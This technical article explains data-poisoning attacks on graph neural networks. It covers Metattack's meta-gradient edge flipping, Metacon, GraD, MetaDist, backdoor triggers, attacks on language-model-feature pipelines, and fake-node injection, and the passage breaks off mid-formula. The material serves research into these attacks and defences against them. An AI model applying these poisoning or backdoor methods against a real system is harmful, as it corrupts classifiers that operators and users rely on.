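# Poisoning attacks on graph neural networks that keep learning from new data

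## Graph classifiers, their training and the ways to attack them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as bank accounts and the payments between them, or atoms and the bonds that join them. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each member of the network by repeatedly combining that member's vector with those of its neighbours, then uses the resulting vectors to make predictions. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) surveys uses of GNNs in fraud detection, drug discovery and epidemic forecasting.

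A GNN learns its behaviour from training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. Poisoning means doing this deliberately to harm the model. Some operators keep training a model after deployment so that it stays current as the world changes. Outside data then keeps entering training, and anyone who can contribute to it gets another chance to poison the model with every update.

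### From a graph to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a network of film actors, for example, the nodes are actors, and an edge joins two actors who appeared in the same film. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges. It has one row and one column per node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The edges in the actor network have no direction, so each one sets both $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ to 1. Each node may also have features, such as the words of the document it represents, which form its row in a second matrix $X$.

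The best-known GNN is the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own vector. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $\tilde A$, that is, each node's number of links plus one. Training adjusts the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which all nodes share, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. For a single node $v$ with neighbours $\mathcal N(v)$ the formula becomes

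$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\;h_u^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\tilde d_u$ is the entry of $\tilde D$ for node $u$. In words: take the vectors of the node and its neighbours, shrink each one according to how many links the two nodes have, add them up, multiply by the learned weights and apply $\sigma$.

The shrinking lets an attacker change how much a node receives from a neighbour without touching the node's own links. Suppose an actor $e$ has worked with $b$ and with $c$, but $b$ and $c$ have never shared a film. The values of $\tilde d$ are 3 for $e$ and 2 for the others, so $b$'s vector enters $e$'s with weight $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$. Adding an edge between $b$ and $c$ makes all three values 3 and lowers the weight to 0.33. Each further layer carries the change one link further.

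To classify a whole graph, the model must turn its many node vectors into one. This step is the readout:

$$h_G=\mathrm{READOUT}\left(\{h_v^{(K)}: v\in G\}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of layers. The usual readouts are the sum and the mean, neither of which depends on the order of the nodes. A last small network turns $h_G$ into a probability for each class. Training then lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true label a low probability, by moving all parameters a little at a time against the loss's gradient.

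Designs differ mostly in how they combine neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, built the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors without shrinking them and passes the total through a small neural network:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\left((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\right).$$

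Summing the features of a node's neighbours preserves the number of neighbours, which averaging loses. When Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature, GNNs that averaged neighbours' features scored exactly 50% on a two-class dataset of online discussions, no better than guessing, while GIN, which sums them, scored above 92%.

### Classifying nodes and classifying graphs

Most research on attacks concerns node classification, in which the model predicts a label for each node of one large graph. A typical example is Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 documents in seven subjects, with 5,429 citation links. Training used 20 labels per subject, 140 in all, but it used the links and word features of every document, including the 1,000 test documents. This setup is called transductive, meaning that the test nodes are in the graph during training and only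 their labels are missing.

In graph classification, each example is a complete graph with one label. Training graphs share no edges with test graphs, so an edge added to a training graph can affect the prediction for a test graph only through the trained parameters. In node classification on a single graph such as Cora, an attacker who adds an edge changes both the data the model trains on and the input from which it later predicts. Results on node classification therefore don't necessarily carry over to graph classification. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists representative attacks, only two of which apply to graph classification, and both work at test time.

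### The film datasets

Yanardag and Vishwanathan (2015), in *Deep Graph Kernels*, introduced two collections of film graphs, IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI, that have since become standard tests for graph classifiers. Each graph is the ego-network of one actor, which consists of the actor, everyone who appeared in a film with that actor, and all the links among these people. *Learning and Interpreting Multi-Multi-Instance Learning Networks* (2018) describes how the graphs were made. Each genre has its own collaboration network, whose edges come only from films of that genre, and every actor's ego-network is extracted from it. A graph's label is the genre of the network it came from, so an actor who works in two genres can supply a graph to each. Some films belong to both Action and Romance; according to *Graph Domain Adaptation* (2021), the Romance network leaves out any film that is already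 in the Action network.

The sizes below come from Morris, Kriege and colleagues (2020), in *TUDataset*, the collection through which most researchers now obtain the files.

| | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-MULTI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphs | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Classes | Action, Romance | Comedy, Romance, Sci-Fi |
| Average nodes per graph | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| Average edges per graph | 96.5 | 65.9 |
| Accuracy of GIN (Xu and colleagues) | 75.1% | 52.3% |

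*Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.tu_dataset*, from the graph learning library PyTorch Geometric, lists a different edge count for IMDB-BINARY, about 193.1, which is what one gets by counting each link once in each direction.

The film graphs are small and dense. An average one has 20 people, and about half of the 190 possible pairs are linked. This density is expected, since each film links all its cast members to one another. Every person is also linked to the central actor, so no two people are more than two links apart. Two layers are therefore enough for one changed edge to influence the vector of everyone in the graph.

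The nodes in the film graphs represent people and have no features such as names, ages or film titles. Xu and colleagues gave each person a one-hot code of their degree, which is a vector of zeros with a single 1 whose position records how many links that person has. Morris and colleagues did the same for their GNNs. Adding an edge between two people therefore opens a new path between them and also changes the input features of both.

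The task is hard when structure is the only evidence. In *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019) looked for graphs that are identical apart from the names of their nodes. In IMDB-BINARY, 57.9% of the graphs have at least one such copy, and 31.8% have a copy with a different label. In IMDB-MULTI, the figures are 80.8% and 74.7%. A GNN that gets only structure must give identical graphs the same answer, so it will be wrong on some of them. These contradictory labels make even the clean IMDB-BINARY data look slightly poisoned, and they are enough to explain why none of the models that Xu and colleagues tried could fit its training set perfectly.

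Xu and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested on each in turn, and their IMDB-BINARY accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. They also chose the stopping point of training that gave the best average on those same ten parts, which slightly inflates the reported accuracy. Morris and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation data and got 72.9% and 49.7% for a close variant of GIN. An attack that lowers accuracy by a point or two will be difficult to see without many repeated runs.

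Both collections are fixed, downloadable research datasets. They contain no dates and don't feed a live film service. To simulate online training on them, an experimenter picks an order and supplies the graphs one at a time or in batches.

### Keeping a model current

In that scenario, suppose a new ego-network $G_t$ with genre $y_t$ arrives at step $t$, and the operator's model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta_{t-1}$. The operator can obtain $\theta_t$ in four common ways.

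Retraining from scratch takes the most computation. The operator adds the new graph to the archive, discards $\theta_{t-1}$, starts from random parameters and trains on the whole archive. Training passes over the data many times (up to 200 in the protocol of Morris and colleagues), so a single false graph contributes to the gradient repeatedly. But the result depends only on the current contents of the archive and on chance, so if the operator finds and deletes the false graph, it has no effect on the next model.

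A warm start avoids most of that computation by continuing training from $\theta_{t-1}$ for a few more passes over the archive or its recent part. The parameters then depend partly on all earlier training, including training on graphs that the operator has since deleted.

The cheapest method, and the most literal form of online learning, takes one gradient step per item:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\left(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(G_t),y_t\right).$$

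Here $\ell$ is the loss on the new graph, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. The operator can discard the graph afterwards. Each graph changes the model once, by an amount that depends on $\eta$ and on how badly the current model classifies that graph, and the order in which graphs arrive now affects the resulting model.

A model trained only on recent items tends to lose what it learned from old ones. Continual learning is the family of methods against such forgetting, and replay is one of the simplest. The operator keeps a memory $M$ of past examples, draws a small sample $B$ from it at each step, and trains on the old and the new together:

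$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[\ell\left(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(G_t),y_t\right)+\frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{(G,y)\in B}\ell\left(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(G),y\right)\right].$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old examples. Replaying clean graphs pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but a poisoned graph that enters the memory can be replayed many times.

All four methods become more complicated when the stream extends one large graph instead of delivering separate graphs, because each new node adds an example and also changes the vectors of the existing nodes it connects to.

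### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning attacks change a model's training data to harm the trained model. Evasion attacks change an input at test time to make a model with fixed parameters give a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues distinguish the two only by whether the model trains on the clean graph or the altered one. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a wider definition of poisoning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also covers crafted samples in the data a system consults at inference.

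*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of evasion of a graph classifier. The attacker takes one test graph, flips an edge (adds it if absent, removes it if present), submits the result to the victim model and observes the class probabilities. The attacker then scores the result by subtracting the log-probability of the correct class from that of the most probable wrong class. The attack succeeds if the score is above zero. If no single flip is enough, the attacker keeps the best one and tries a second.

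An attacker can change even a small graph in many ways. In a film graph of twenty people, there are 1,125,180 ways to flip three of the 190 pairs. Checking one of these options takes a single query in an evasion attack, but a poisoning attack requires training a new model for each one, which makes the search a two-level optimisation problem.

A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In the film example, the trigger might be a small group of people with a fixed arrangement of links. The attacker plants it in some training graphs labeled Romance, and the model later labels any graph containing the group as Romance while classifying other graphs as usual. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025), a paper on network intrusion detection, classes backdoors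 as a combination of poisoning and evasion because the attacker must act both in training and at test time. It also treats poisoning and backdoors as the less frequent danger in deployed systems, because they require access to the training pipeline. That is fair for a model trained once on data that its owner collected privately, but much less convincing for a model that trains on whatever its users submit, because any user can then supply training data.

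### Goals, knowledge and budget

An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy, cause one particular wrong answer, or install a trigger. Researchers call the first goal untargeted and the second targeted, but they use "targeted" in two ways. For node classification, Jin and colleagues use it for an attack on a small chosen set of nodes. For graph classification, they use it for an attack that pushes a given graph into a specific class, as do Wan and colleagues. Success rates under these definitions don't measure the same thing. With three genres, for example, it is easier to get a comedy classified as anything else than to get it classified as science fiction.

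Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. This is seldom realistic, but it shows how much damage an attack could do. Definitions of a black-box attacker vary. Jin and colleagues assume the attacker lacks the parameters and the training labels but has the graph and its features and can query the model; Wan and colleagues allow only queries. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) says such an attacker may know the model's architecture or part of the training data. A grey-box attacker who has the training labels can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, and design the attack on that. A model that keeps learning leaves more to guess, such as when it updates, what learning rate it uses and which old examples it replays.

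The budget is the number of edges, nodes, labels or graphs that the attacker may change or add. For one graph, Jin and colleagues write a typical budget as

$$\|\hat A-A\|_0+\|\hat X-X\|_0\le\Delta,$$

where $\hat A$ and $\hat X$ are the altered matrices and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ from zero. One new film partnership changes two entries of $A$, so whether $\Delta=10$ means ten edges or five depends on the convention. The limit is partly a stand-in for stealth. People can look at an altered photograph and judge whether the change shows, but Jin and colleagues count it among the special difficulties of graphs that nobody has a good measure of when a change is noticeable. Five extra links may pass unseen in a large cast and look absurd in a small one. For a collection of graphs it is often more natural to count whole false graphs or wrong labels, and 1% of IMDB-BINARY is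 ten graphs. In a stream the budget also needs a period. One false graph in every batch of ten is a far greater power than one false graph in total.

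## Choosing which edges to change when the model will be retrained

An attacker who may change a few hundred edges has to choose them before the victim's model exists. The victim will train on the changed graph, so every possible set of changes leads to a different model, and the attacker wants the set that leads to the worst one. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the problem for node classification as

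$$\max_{\hat A\in\Phi(A)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A,X),y\right)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(\hat A,X),y\right).$$

The set $\Phi(A)$ contains every graph the budget allows, $y$ denotes the labels, and $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is large when the trained model is wrong on the nodes the attacker cares about. The problem has two levels because each candidate $\hat A$ has its own $\theta^*$, whereas in an evasion attack $\theta^*$ stays fixed. This formulation has hardly changed in years, and *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) still uses it for an attacker who sees the graph and the labels, a grey-box setting it describes as the common one.

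There are too many combinations of edge changes to try them all. Cora-ML, a citation network used in many of these experiments, has 2,810 nodes and so 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 399 flips. Attackers use gradients instead, but it is difficult to compute a gradient that includes the effect of training.

### What a fixed-parameter gradient misses

Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ that trains on one number $a$ by minimising $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$. The attacker controls $a$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta-a$, so a training step of size $\eta$ gives

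$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta(\theta_t-a)=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta a.$$

After $T$ steps from a starting value $\theta_0$, the parameter and its sensitivity to the data are

$$\theta_T=(1-\eta)^T\theta_0+\left[1-(1-\eta)^T\right]a,\qquad \frac{d\theta_T}{da}=1-(1-\eta)^T.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=10$ the sensitivity is 0.65. Starting from zero, ten steps bring $\theta$ to 0.65 if $a=1$ and to 0.98 if $a=1.5$.

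Suppose the attacker wants to make the final $\theta$ as large as possible, but trains the model first, freezes $\theta$ at 0.65 and then computes the gradient of $\theta$ with respect to $a$. The gradient is zero because the frozen $\theta$ doesn't depend on $a$, so an attacker who relied on it would conclude that changing the data is useless.

For a graph, the full gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

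The first term measures how an edge affects the predictions of a trained model, and the second measures how it affects training. Researchers call their sum the meta-gradient. In node classification on a single graph, the first term is usually not zero, and an attack that ignores the second term can still find harmful edges. In the film collections, where training and test graphs are separate, the first term is zero, as in the one-parameter example.

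### How Metattack works

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first such attack on GNNs, and later papers call it Metattack. The idea comes from hyperparameter tuning, where one differentiates through a whole training run to improve a setting such as the learning rate. Zügner and Günnemann treated the adjacency matrix as the hyperparameter and looked for values that make the trained model worse. Their attacker sees the graph, the node features and the training labels, but not the victim model's architecture or weights.

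The attacker therefore needs a surrogate, and uses a two-layer graph convolutional network without the function $\sigma$ between the layers:

$$f_\theta(A,X)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\bar A^2XW\right),\qquad \bar A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $W$ is the only thing to train.

The attacker also lacks the labels of the test nodes, whose misclassification is the whole point. So the first step is to train the surrogate on the clean graph and take its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as stand-ins, or pseudo-labels. The attack loss is the surrogate's classification loss against these pseudo-labels. (A variant uses the loss on the training nodes and their true labels.)

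Next the attacker draws new random weights and trains the surrogate on the current graph $\hat A$, for 100 gradient steps in the main experiments. The attacker then differentiates back through all of those steps. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, the sensitivity of the weights to the graph follows the recursion

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\hat A}=\frac{d\theta_t}{d\hat A}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{d\hat A}\left[\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta_t}(\hat A,X)\right)\right].$$

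The derivative of the weights with respect to the graph starts at zero, because the random starting weights don't depend on the graph. The bracket depends on the graph both directly and through $\theta_t$. Tracking both dependencies through every training step is called "unrolling" the training. In the one-parameter example, the same recursion gives 0, 0.1, 0.19 and so on, reaching 0.65 at the tenth step.

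The result is one number $g_{uv}$ for every pair of nodes, the rate at which the attack loss would rise if the entry $\hat A_{uv}$ grew slightly. But an entry can only be 0 or 1, and adding a small fraction of an edge is impossible. Zügner and Günnemann convert the gradient into a score for flipping the pair:

$$S(u,v)=g_{uv}\left(1-2\hat A_{uv}\right).$$

The score equals the gradient for an unlinked pair and the negative of the gradient for a linked pair, where the only possible change is to delete the edge. For example, suppose $g_{uv}=-0.5$. If the edge exists, deleting it has a score of $+0.5$. If it doesn't exist, adding it has a score of $-0.5$, so the attacker doesn't add it.

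Within the budget, the attacker flips the pair with the highest score, provided that no node loses its last edge and the graph's degree distribution changes only slightly. The attacker then trains a new surrogate on the changed graph and scores the pairs again, because each flip changes how much harm the others would do. A 5% budget on Cora-ML takes 399 rounds. When the budget runs out, the victim trains its own model on the final graph. The search is greedy, so it can miss edges that do harm only in combination. Each score also only estimates the effect of a whole flip, using the gradient at the current graph.

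### The results of 2019

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on Cora-ML, Citeseer (another citation network, with 2,110 nodes) and PolBlogs (1,222 political blogs and the links between them). They labelled 10% of the nodes, repeated each attack on five random choices of labelled nodes and trained ten victim models per attack. The table shows a graph convolutional network's percentage accuracy on the unlabelled nodes, converted from the paper's error rates.

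| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| 5%, at random, knowing all labels | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| 5%, fixed-parameter gradient | 82.8 | 71.7 | 92.2 |
| 1%, Metattack | 83.0 | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| 5%, Metattack | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |
| 10%, Metattack | 65.5 | 61.4 | 73.9 |

The row for the fixed-parameter gradient matches the one-parameter example. The attack is almost useless when it ignores how the edges affect training, even though it still accounts for their direct effect. The attack also depends heavily on its budget. Changing 1% of the edges lowered the victim's accuracy by less than a percentage point on the two citation networks. With 5% changed, the graph neural network did worse on Citeseer than a logistic regression that ignored the edges.

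In another experiment, they separated the damage to the weights from the damage to the graph. They trained one set of weights on clean Cora-ML and another on a version with 25% of the edges changed, then tested each set on both graphs. The clean weights reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while the poisoned weights reached only about 52% on the clean graph, so nearly all the harm was in the weights. This result matters for classifying whole graphs, where poisoning can work only through the weights, but it comes from a single dataset and an unusually large attack budget.

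It is less clear why the chosen edges do so much harm. On Cora-ML, about 81% of the changes were additions, and 71% of all changes linked two nodes of different classes. Such links harm a GNN that combines neighbours' vectors, but they don't seem to fully explain the damage. The random attack in the table adds edges only between classes and deletes them only within classes, using the true label of every node, yet it barely works. Zügner and Günnemann compared the added edges with the original ones on path length, centrality and degree, found only slight differences, and left the question open.

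The attack also did less damage when the attacker saw less of the graph. On Cora-ML, changing 10% of the edges left accuracy at 78.8% when the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes, compared with 65.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph.

### Cheaper and stronger gradients

Exact unrolling requires second derivatives and enough memory for the weights at every training step. Zügner and Günnemann tried two approximations that use first derivatives only. One is the fixed-parameter gradient in the table. The other computes the fixed-parameter gradient at every step of training and adds them up:

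$$g\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat A}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_{\hat A}\mathcal L_{\text{self}}(\theta_t)\right],$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss against the pseudo-labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The sum favours edges that raised the loss on average along the way. With 5% of edges changed and $\lambda=1$, accuracy fell to 78.2% on Cora-ML, 68.1% on Citeseer and 88.1% on PolBlogs. With $\lambda=0.5$ the figures were 79.3%, 71.4% and 80.2%. So the approximation recovers much of the damage, but no single setting does so everywhere. It also made a larger graph feasible: on PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, a 5% budget lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.6%.

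Simulating the victim's training more fully doesn't always help. Unrolling 10 steps instead of 100 made the attack stronger on Cora-ML (70.3% accuracy instead of 75.5%) and weaker on the other two datasets. The surrogate may differ from the victim, so a more accurate gradient for the surrogate isn't necessarily better for attacking the victim. The backdoor attack in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also simplifies the simulation, training its surrogate for a limited number of inner steps and then using a first-order approximation.

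Instead of using meta-gradients, an attacker could run an evasion attack on a trained surrogate and give the victim the resulting graph to train on. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this is almost always weaker than using meta-gradients. They also introduced Meta-PGD, which is often stronger than the greedy search that flips one edge at a time. It gives every pair of nodes a probability of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together along the meta-gradient, scaling them back whenever the expected number of flips exceeds the budget. It then draws several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most harmful. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts its step sizes, can weaken Metattack. Published accuracies under attack are therefore upper limits on the accuracy a victim would keep, since a more careful attacker might do more damage.

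### Changes that cluster around the labelled nodes

Metattack spreads its edge flips very unevenly. In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhan and Pei (2021) found that on Cora, with a budget of 20% of all edges, it made more flips among the training nodes than there had originally been edges among them. When they trained the victim on the same poisoned graph but with the labelled validation nodes instead of the training nodes, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 80.5%, so most of the damage depended on which labelled nodes the victim trained on.

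Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) measured the pattern and traced its cause in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. On Citeseer, with 10% of nodes labelled and a 5% budget, they counted an average of 4.5 flips between two labelled nodes, 177.5 between a labelled and an unlabelled node, and 0.5 between two unlabelled nodes. Pairs with at least one labelled node make up about 19% of all pairs but received over 99% of the flips. An attack that followed ordinary gradients without unrolling put about two thirds of its flips between unlabelled nodes.

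The second term of the meta-gradient, the training term, explains why the flips concentrate around labelled nodes. The surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes, so an edge affects training only by changing what reaches a labelled node. Yoon and colleagues computed the two terms separately and found that the direct term was about equally large for all three kinds of pair, while the training term was far larger for pairs that included a labelled node. When they froze the surrogate's weights, which removes the training term, the flips spread out and the attack became much weaker.

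Their remedy, Metacon, keeps the training term but lets unlabelled nodes contribute to it by adding a contrastive loss, which needs no labels, to the surrogate's training. The loss compares the graph with a randomly altered copy, rewarding similar predictions for the same node in both graphs and penalising similar predictions for different nodes. With a 5% budget, the less computationally demanding of Metacon's two versions lowered the accuracy of a graph convolutional network to 75.3% on Cora, 63.9% on Citeseer, 75.2% on PolBlogs and 75.7% on Cora-ML, compared with 76.9%, 65.9%, 76.6% and 76.4% for Metattack in the same experiment. Metacon's advantage is at most two points, with standard deviations of around one point over five runs, so the edges between unlabelled nodes seem to add only a little.

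The attacks also remain hard to run on large graphs. Yoon and colleagues had to split the Reddit graph, which has 231,443 nodes, into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes and attack each piece. Changing 0.05% of the edges lowered accuracy from 95.17% to 94.94%.

### Spending the budget on undecided nodes

A second weakness of Metattack is its attack loss, which Peng and Xu (2026) analyze in *Surrogate as Teacher*. For each node, the loss is the cross-entropy $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the node's pseudo-label. The size of its gradient with respect to the surrogate's scores is $2(1-q)$. This is 1 for a borderline node with $q=0.5$, but 1.96 for a node with $q=0.02$, which the surrogate already misclassifies. The attacker therefore uses much of the budget to lower $q$ further on nodes that are already misclassified.

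GraD, an attack from 2022, replaces the loss with $-q$, whose gradient has size $2q(1-q)$, or 0.5 for the undecided node and 0.04 for the lost one. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) compares five poisoning attacks on a graph convolutional network. Metattack and GraD did the most damage at small budgets.

Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, works with two surrogates. A teacher starts out trained on the clean graph, and a student trains on the changed graph in each round. The attacker looks for the flip that drives their predictions furthest apart, measured by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

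$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

averaged over the unlabelled nodes, where $q_c$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to class $c$. The teacher's full set of probabilities replaces the single pseudo-label, so a doubtful guess no longer counts as a certain one. The gradient of this divergence is small both where the two models agree and where the student is confidently wrong, and it is large in between. In an attack on Cora it was more than ten times as large as GraD's for undecided nodes.

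Peng and Xu also update the teacher as the graph changes, taking a single gradient step per round with the student's gradient. A fixed teacher would give outdated guidance, and one retrained from scratch on the changed graph would just become a copy of the student.

Their tests changed 5% of the edges and trained ten victims per attack. The accuracies below, in percent, are for a graph convolutional network.

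| | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean graph | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Metacon, cheaper version | 76.9 | 65.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist, ordinary divergence | 75.0 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| MetaDist, teacher never changes | 68.4 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

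Most of the improvement comes from the loss function. Returning the divergence to its ordinary form, which again favours lost nodes, weakens the attack by 5 to 10 points. Freezing the teacher weakens it by 1 to 4 points. MetaDist is less effective against a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Cora, that model's accuracy fell by about six points, from 84.4% to 78.6%, while the convolutional network's fell by over fifteen.

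Small differences between attacks call for caution because results vary between laboratories. In the table, Metacon does less damage than Metattack on Cora, but Yoon and colleagues found the reverse. They also measured 76.8% for GraD on Cora at the same budget, seven points above Peng and Xu's figure. Such gaps are larger than many of the improvements in this literature, so only comparisons within one experiment mean much.

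### Victims with features from language models

Most of these experiments use older kinds of node features, such as which words occur in a document. Many current systems would feed the text to a language model and pass the resulting vectors to the GNN. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight ways of producing such features with three kinds of GNN, giving 24 victim models. They trained these models on four graphs: Cora, PubMed, a sample of Amazon products that customers bought together, and a sample of computer science papers from 2023 or later. They ran six attacks on the edges and three on the text.

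When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, a graph convolutional network scored higher with the best language-model features for each graph than with simple features: 80.6% versus 74.6% on Cora, 84.9% versus 74.1% on PubMed, 84.3% versus 63.8% on the products, and 71.3% versus 51.0% on the recent papers.

Most of each of the last two gaps existed before the attack. The relative drops that Ma and colleagues report imply that the advantage on the recent papers was about 17 points on the clean graph and 20 on the poisoned one. On the products, it hardly changed. Language-model features make the classifier much better and, in most cases, somewhat more robust. One exception is PubMed, where features from the model LLaMA-2 led to a relative drop of 16.9%, compared with 14.0% for simple features.

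The language models might have seen the older datasets, including the answers, during their own training. The advantage persisted on the recent papers, for which this is largely ruled out. Ma and colleagues also trained one of the language models on increasing shares of the test data. Its accuracy under attack rose, but the attack still reduced its accuracy by about the same proportion.

A more serious doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Under Metattack with the same 20% budget, Zhan and Pei's network fell to 55.9% accuracy on Cora, while the simple-feature network of Ma and colleagues stayed at 74.6%. Their attacker also knew nothing about the victim model, so the results don't cover edge changes designed around language-model features. Combining attacks did more harm in some cases. On PubMed, rewriting sentences in the training texts as well as changing edges lowered one victim's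 accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1%, although for many other victims the text changes made less than a percentage point of difference.

### One graph, free edits and one training run

All of these edge attacks assume that the attacker can add or delete any edge in the graph. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) describes this as a severe practical limit, because outsiders seldom have permission to change existing parts of a graph. Someone who can submit new films to a database usually can't erase the collaborations already in it, and would have to use new nodes or false labels instead.

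They also assume that the graph does not change. The attacker computes every flip on one snapshot, and the victim trains on that snapshot with the flips applied. If new nodes arrive in the meantime, degrees change, and so do the weights with which neighbours influence one another. New labels may matter more, because Zhan and Pei's victim recovered almost 25 points by training on different labelled nodes, and an operator who keeps labelling new data keeps changing the training set.

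Finally, Metattack unrolls a single training run from random weights, which fits an operator who retrains from scratch on the poisoned graph. An operator who uses a warm start begins from weights trained on earlier data and continues training on data the attacker has never seen. In the one-parameter example, ten further steps on a clean value would cut the attacker's influence from 0.65 to 0.23, but a gradient computed only through step ten does not account for those steps.

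## Adding fake nodes and false labels

Anyone can open an account on a social network, fill in a profile and connect with members who accept their requests. Many platforms also let users supply labels, for instance by choosing a category for a post. Changing the links between other members is harder. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that an attacker would have to break into the database or persuade the members themselves to add and delete links.

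### What the attacker can still choose

With fake nodes added, the adjacency and feature matrices become

$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A&B^\top\\B&C\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\X_{\text{fake}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker cannot change $A$ or $X$. They can choose only the links between fake and existing nodes ($B$), the links among the fake nodes ($C$), and the fake nodes' features ($X_{\text{fake}}$). The problem is still bilevel because the victim trains on the enlarged graph.

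An attacker who can only add fake nodes has far fewer links to consider than one who can change links between real nodes. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, while 68 fake nodes add only 186,422 possible links, about 5% as many. But the attacker can design the new nodes' features and sometimes their labels. The attacker can't delete a real link but can reduce its weight. In a GNN that averages over a node and its neighbours, a node with two neighbours gives each a weight of 1/3. Adding three fake neighbours lowers that to 1/6.

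### The fake-node attack of 2018

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, start from a set $S$ of target nodes and maximise

$$J=\sum_{i\in S}\left(\max_c f_{ic}-f_{iy_i}\right),$$

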